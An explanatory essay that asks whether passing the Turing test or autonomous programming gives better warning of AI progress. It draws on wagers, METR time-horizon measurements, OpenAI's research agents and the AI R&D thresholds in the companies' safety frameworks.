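In September 2025, the median forecast for all four conditions was April 2027. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test would be the hardest condition because it was the only one in which people try to make the machine fail. The silver medal is no longer a usable milestone because the competition stopped after 2019 without awarding it. In March 2025, Metaculus resolved *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021) as "Ambiguous".

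The second question sets a higher bar, according to the conditions reproduced on Longterm Wiki. The Turing test lasts two hours, players can send pictures and sound, and the judges are told to ask hard questions and expose the machine. The same system must also assemble a model car with a robot, do well on exams in dozens of subjects, and solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems. The separate programming requirement makes sense only if a system might pass the Turing test without being able to program.

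A bet from 2002 has the most detailed terms. In *Bet 1*, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor (2002) predicted that no computer would have passed the Turing test by 2029, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake will go to the winner's chosen charity. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002), on Writings by Ray Kurzweil, three judges each interview the computer and three people, spending two hours with each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must be at least as good as that of two of the three people.

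GPT-4.5's five-minute games fall far short of those terms. The bet was still open in 2025, when traders on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance. Forecasters answering Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave him 85 per cent.

In 2022 Elon Musk said he would be surprised if general AI hadn't arrived by 2029, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. Marcus listed five things he thought AI still wouldn't be able to do by then, and Musk would win if AI could do at least three. One was to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language or by talking to a non-expert user. Gluing together code from existing libraries wouldn't count (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Other people raised the stake to $500,000, but Musk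 didn't respond.

At the end of 2024 Marcus found someone to bet against him, Miles Brundage, who had recently left his job as a policy adviser at OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The loser pays charity, $2,000 if it is Marcus and $20,000 if it is Brundage. The programming task has the same wording as in 2022, and none of the ten is a Turing test. The best model in Li and colleagues' experiment with freelance jobs completed 67 per cent of them, which falls short of "reliably". Marcus's condition is also stricter than what employers ask of professional programmers, who rarely write 10,000 lines without a bug and use existing libraries all the time.

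### How much programming machines do alone

The best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

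chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. A model with an eight-hour horizon and a β of 0.6 will complete about 86 per cent of one-hour tasks and 80 per cent of tasks that take about 1.6 hours. You therefore can't count on a model with a horizon of a working day to finish a day's work.

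In March 2025 the longest horizon of any public model was about an hour. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks. They also found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. All these tasks have answers that METR can check.

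Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code. A year later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI wrote about 90 per cent of the code at his company. These figures are weak evidence of autonomy, because an engineer may have specified and checked every line.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. For every day that a person in its research organisation worked, its agents ran for the equivalent of 3.1 working days. This figure measures how long the agents ran, not what they produced, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes it as three days of research output.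 People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Researchers also handed over very little high-level planning.

A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex jobs on the code that runs finished models. Working on that code is much closer to what people usually mean by programming than checking training runs is.

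In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) used figures from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their models could complete 80 per cent of the time in real work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports his estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives about nine hours and six hours for the same models, which is 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, an objection Naam discusses. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tried six models, including those two, on tasks from its own work, none met the standard it expects of an employee.

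### The order of events

| Date | Ability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Programming | Codex solved 28.8 per cent of a set of short problems on its first attempt |
| February 2022 | Programming | DeepMind's AlphaCode ranked near the middle of the field in programming contests |
| November 2022 | Conversation | OpenAI released ChatGPT |
| May 2024 | Conversation | Jones and Bergen reported that judges took GPT-4 for a person in 54 per cent of five-minute chats with a single partner |
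| March 2025 | Programming | METR put the longest time horizon at about an hour |
| March 2025 | Conversation | Jones and Bergen reported that GPT-4.5, with a persona prompt, had passed a five-minute three-party test |
| May 2025 | Programming | The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code of its own coding agent |
| February 2026 | Programming | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of about 12 hours |
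| May 2026 | Conversation | Finnish judges did no better than chance against ChatGPT 5.2 in a small test |
| September 2026 | Programming | OpenAI announced its "research intern" |
| November 2026 | Programming | METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours |

These dates support several answers. In the next table, the rows are standards for conversation, the columns are standards for programming, and each cell shows which ability reached its standard first.

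| | Writes short functions from a description (2021) | Completes half of tasks that take a person a working day (2026) | Reliably builds and maintains software from a goal (not yet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fools 30 per cent of judges in five minutes (2014) | Conversation | Conversation | Conversation |
| Passes a five-minute three-party test (2025) | Programming | Conversation | Conversation |
| Passes a test of several hours with skilled judges (not yet shown) | Programming | Programming | Undecided |

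The language-first argument concerns the strictest standards for both conversation and programming, and the order in which machines meet those standards is still undecided. The 2014 contest is weak evidence that conversation came first, because a program that posed as a 13-year-old boy is a poor example of adult language. Codex doesn't settle the question in favor of programming either, since nobody ever argued that a machine needs an adult's understanding of life to write a ten-line function.

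Models can do a day's programming, and none has been shown to pass a long Turing test with skilled judges. This combination, in the middle cell of the bottom row, would disprove the prerequisite claim only if one of those models had taken such a test and failed. Jones and Bergen were still proposing one in 2026, and most of the models in published Turing tests are older than those that can do a day's programming. METR's tasks also have checkable answers, so they leave out much of what the clinic manager's email requires.

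### What would have served as a warning

In their 2009 survey, Goertzel and colleagues treated passing the Turing test as the point at which AI might become dangerous. They asked experts how likely a bad outcome for humanity would be if the first general AI to pass came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the experts put the chance above 60 per cent in every case.

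Suppose a government had decided in 2020 to restrict AI research once a machine passed the Turing test. If it meant a five-minute test, the restrictions would have started in March 2025, when the best models could do about an hour's worth of programming. Twenty months later, they could do 27 hours' worth. That is useful notice, but the timing depended a good deal on luck, because the pass required a persona prompt. The government also couldn't have told from the result how quickly AI programming was improving, so it wouldn't have known how much time it had left.

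If the government had chosen the two-hour test, it might still be waiting for a warning, while OpenAI's agents run for three working days for every day its researchers work. A strict test is more convincing when a machine passes, but it is expensive to run and companies have little reason to pay for it. A government that relied on one would have to organise regular tests itself, or it could mistake a lack of testing for a lack of ability.

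Direct measures of programming gave a better forecast. When METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, they had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Starting from one hour, that rate gives about seven hours after twenty months. Doubling every four months, the faster rate in more recent data, gives 32 hours. METR reported 27 hours, on a different set of tasks. Even using the slower rate, a government would have expected machines that could do most of a day's programming by late 2026.

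Cotra, who now works at METR, had a similar experience. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, after seeing the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her guess was much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours is close to that guess, though the two aren't strictly comparable because the tasks changed.

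### Thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model acquires them. All three frameworks include the ability to do AI research. The table gives the thresholds from versions published in 2025.

| Framework | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
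|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Improves itself without people, shown either by a superhuman research agent or by a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Can do all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Speeds up progress so much that one year brings as much as two average years between 2018 and 2024 |
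| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

None of these thresholds involves a conversation test. The closest thing in any of the three frameworks is Google DeepMind's separate threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns models that can change people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework, from 2023, and dropped the category in 2025. Both companies worried about what a persuasive machine could do to people, and neither treated skill in conversation as a sign that a model was about to improve itself.

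The thresholds differ in how early they can provide a warning. A company can test whether a model does an entry-level researcher's job before putting it to work. But it can find out whether progress has doubled only after progress has begun to speed up, when the self-improvement the threshold is meant to detect may already be under way. OpenAI's higher threshold includes a research agent, which is meant as an early indicator, and faster generation of models, which is meant as a late one.

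When a threshold is met, a company only has to keep its own promises. Kahn describes the frameworks as voluntary and reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants governments and outside auditors to enforce them.

### Measuring programming directly

The companies' choice makes sense. If the danger is a machine that can improve AI, testing for that ability directly requires no theory about how language relates to code. Such a test doesn't reward a model for using slang or pretending to forget things, and researchers can repeat it with every new model. It would also detect a system like AlphaDev, if one ever became capable enough, whereas a conversation test would miss it.

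But programming has become harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge in their title. One reason is that the tasks are long. To time three people on each of fifty 27-hour tasks, METR would have to pay for 4,050 hours of skilled work, or about two years of one person's time. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be ten times as long a year later. The same exercise would then take about twenty years of work, and each person would need nearly seven weeks to finish one task.

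METR therefore estimates most of the human times in its new set of tasks, as Faisal reports. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times affect METR's earlier chart. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be as short as 12 hours or as long as 62. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks were long enough to test it.

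The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

A doubling may not always mean the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between two and thirty minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a thirty-minute one with little improvement, while the next tenfold increase, to five hours, required much more improvement. The rapid rise in the chart's early years thus partly reflected which tasks take people a long time.

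Work without a checkable answer is the hardest to measure. Agents did worse when maintainers reviewed their code than when tests scored it, and Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers have concentrated their training. So the existing measures work best for the kind of programming that models have practiced most. METR has only a few tasks that involve deciding what to build, including the one on designing evaluations. According to Faisal, METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" on that task a year earlier, and in November it rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though METR still couldn't use any of the designs. That is a sign of progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from it.

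Another approach is to measure how much research has sped up inside a company. METR did this at Anthropic in October 2026, and Newsroom America reports its conclusion that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. That is roughly the higher threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy, and Naam writes that the company expects to reach such a threshold soon. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers outside the company can't judge which is right.
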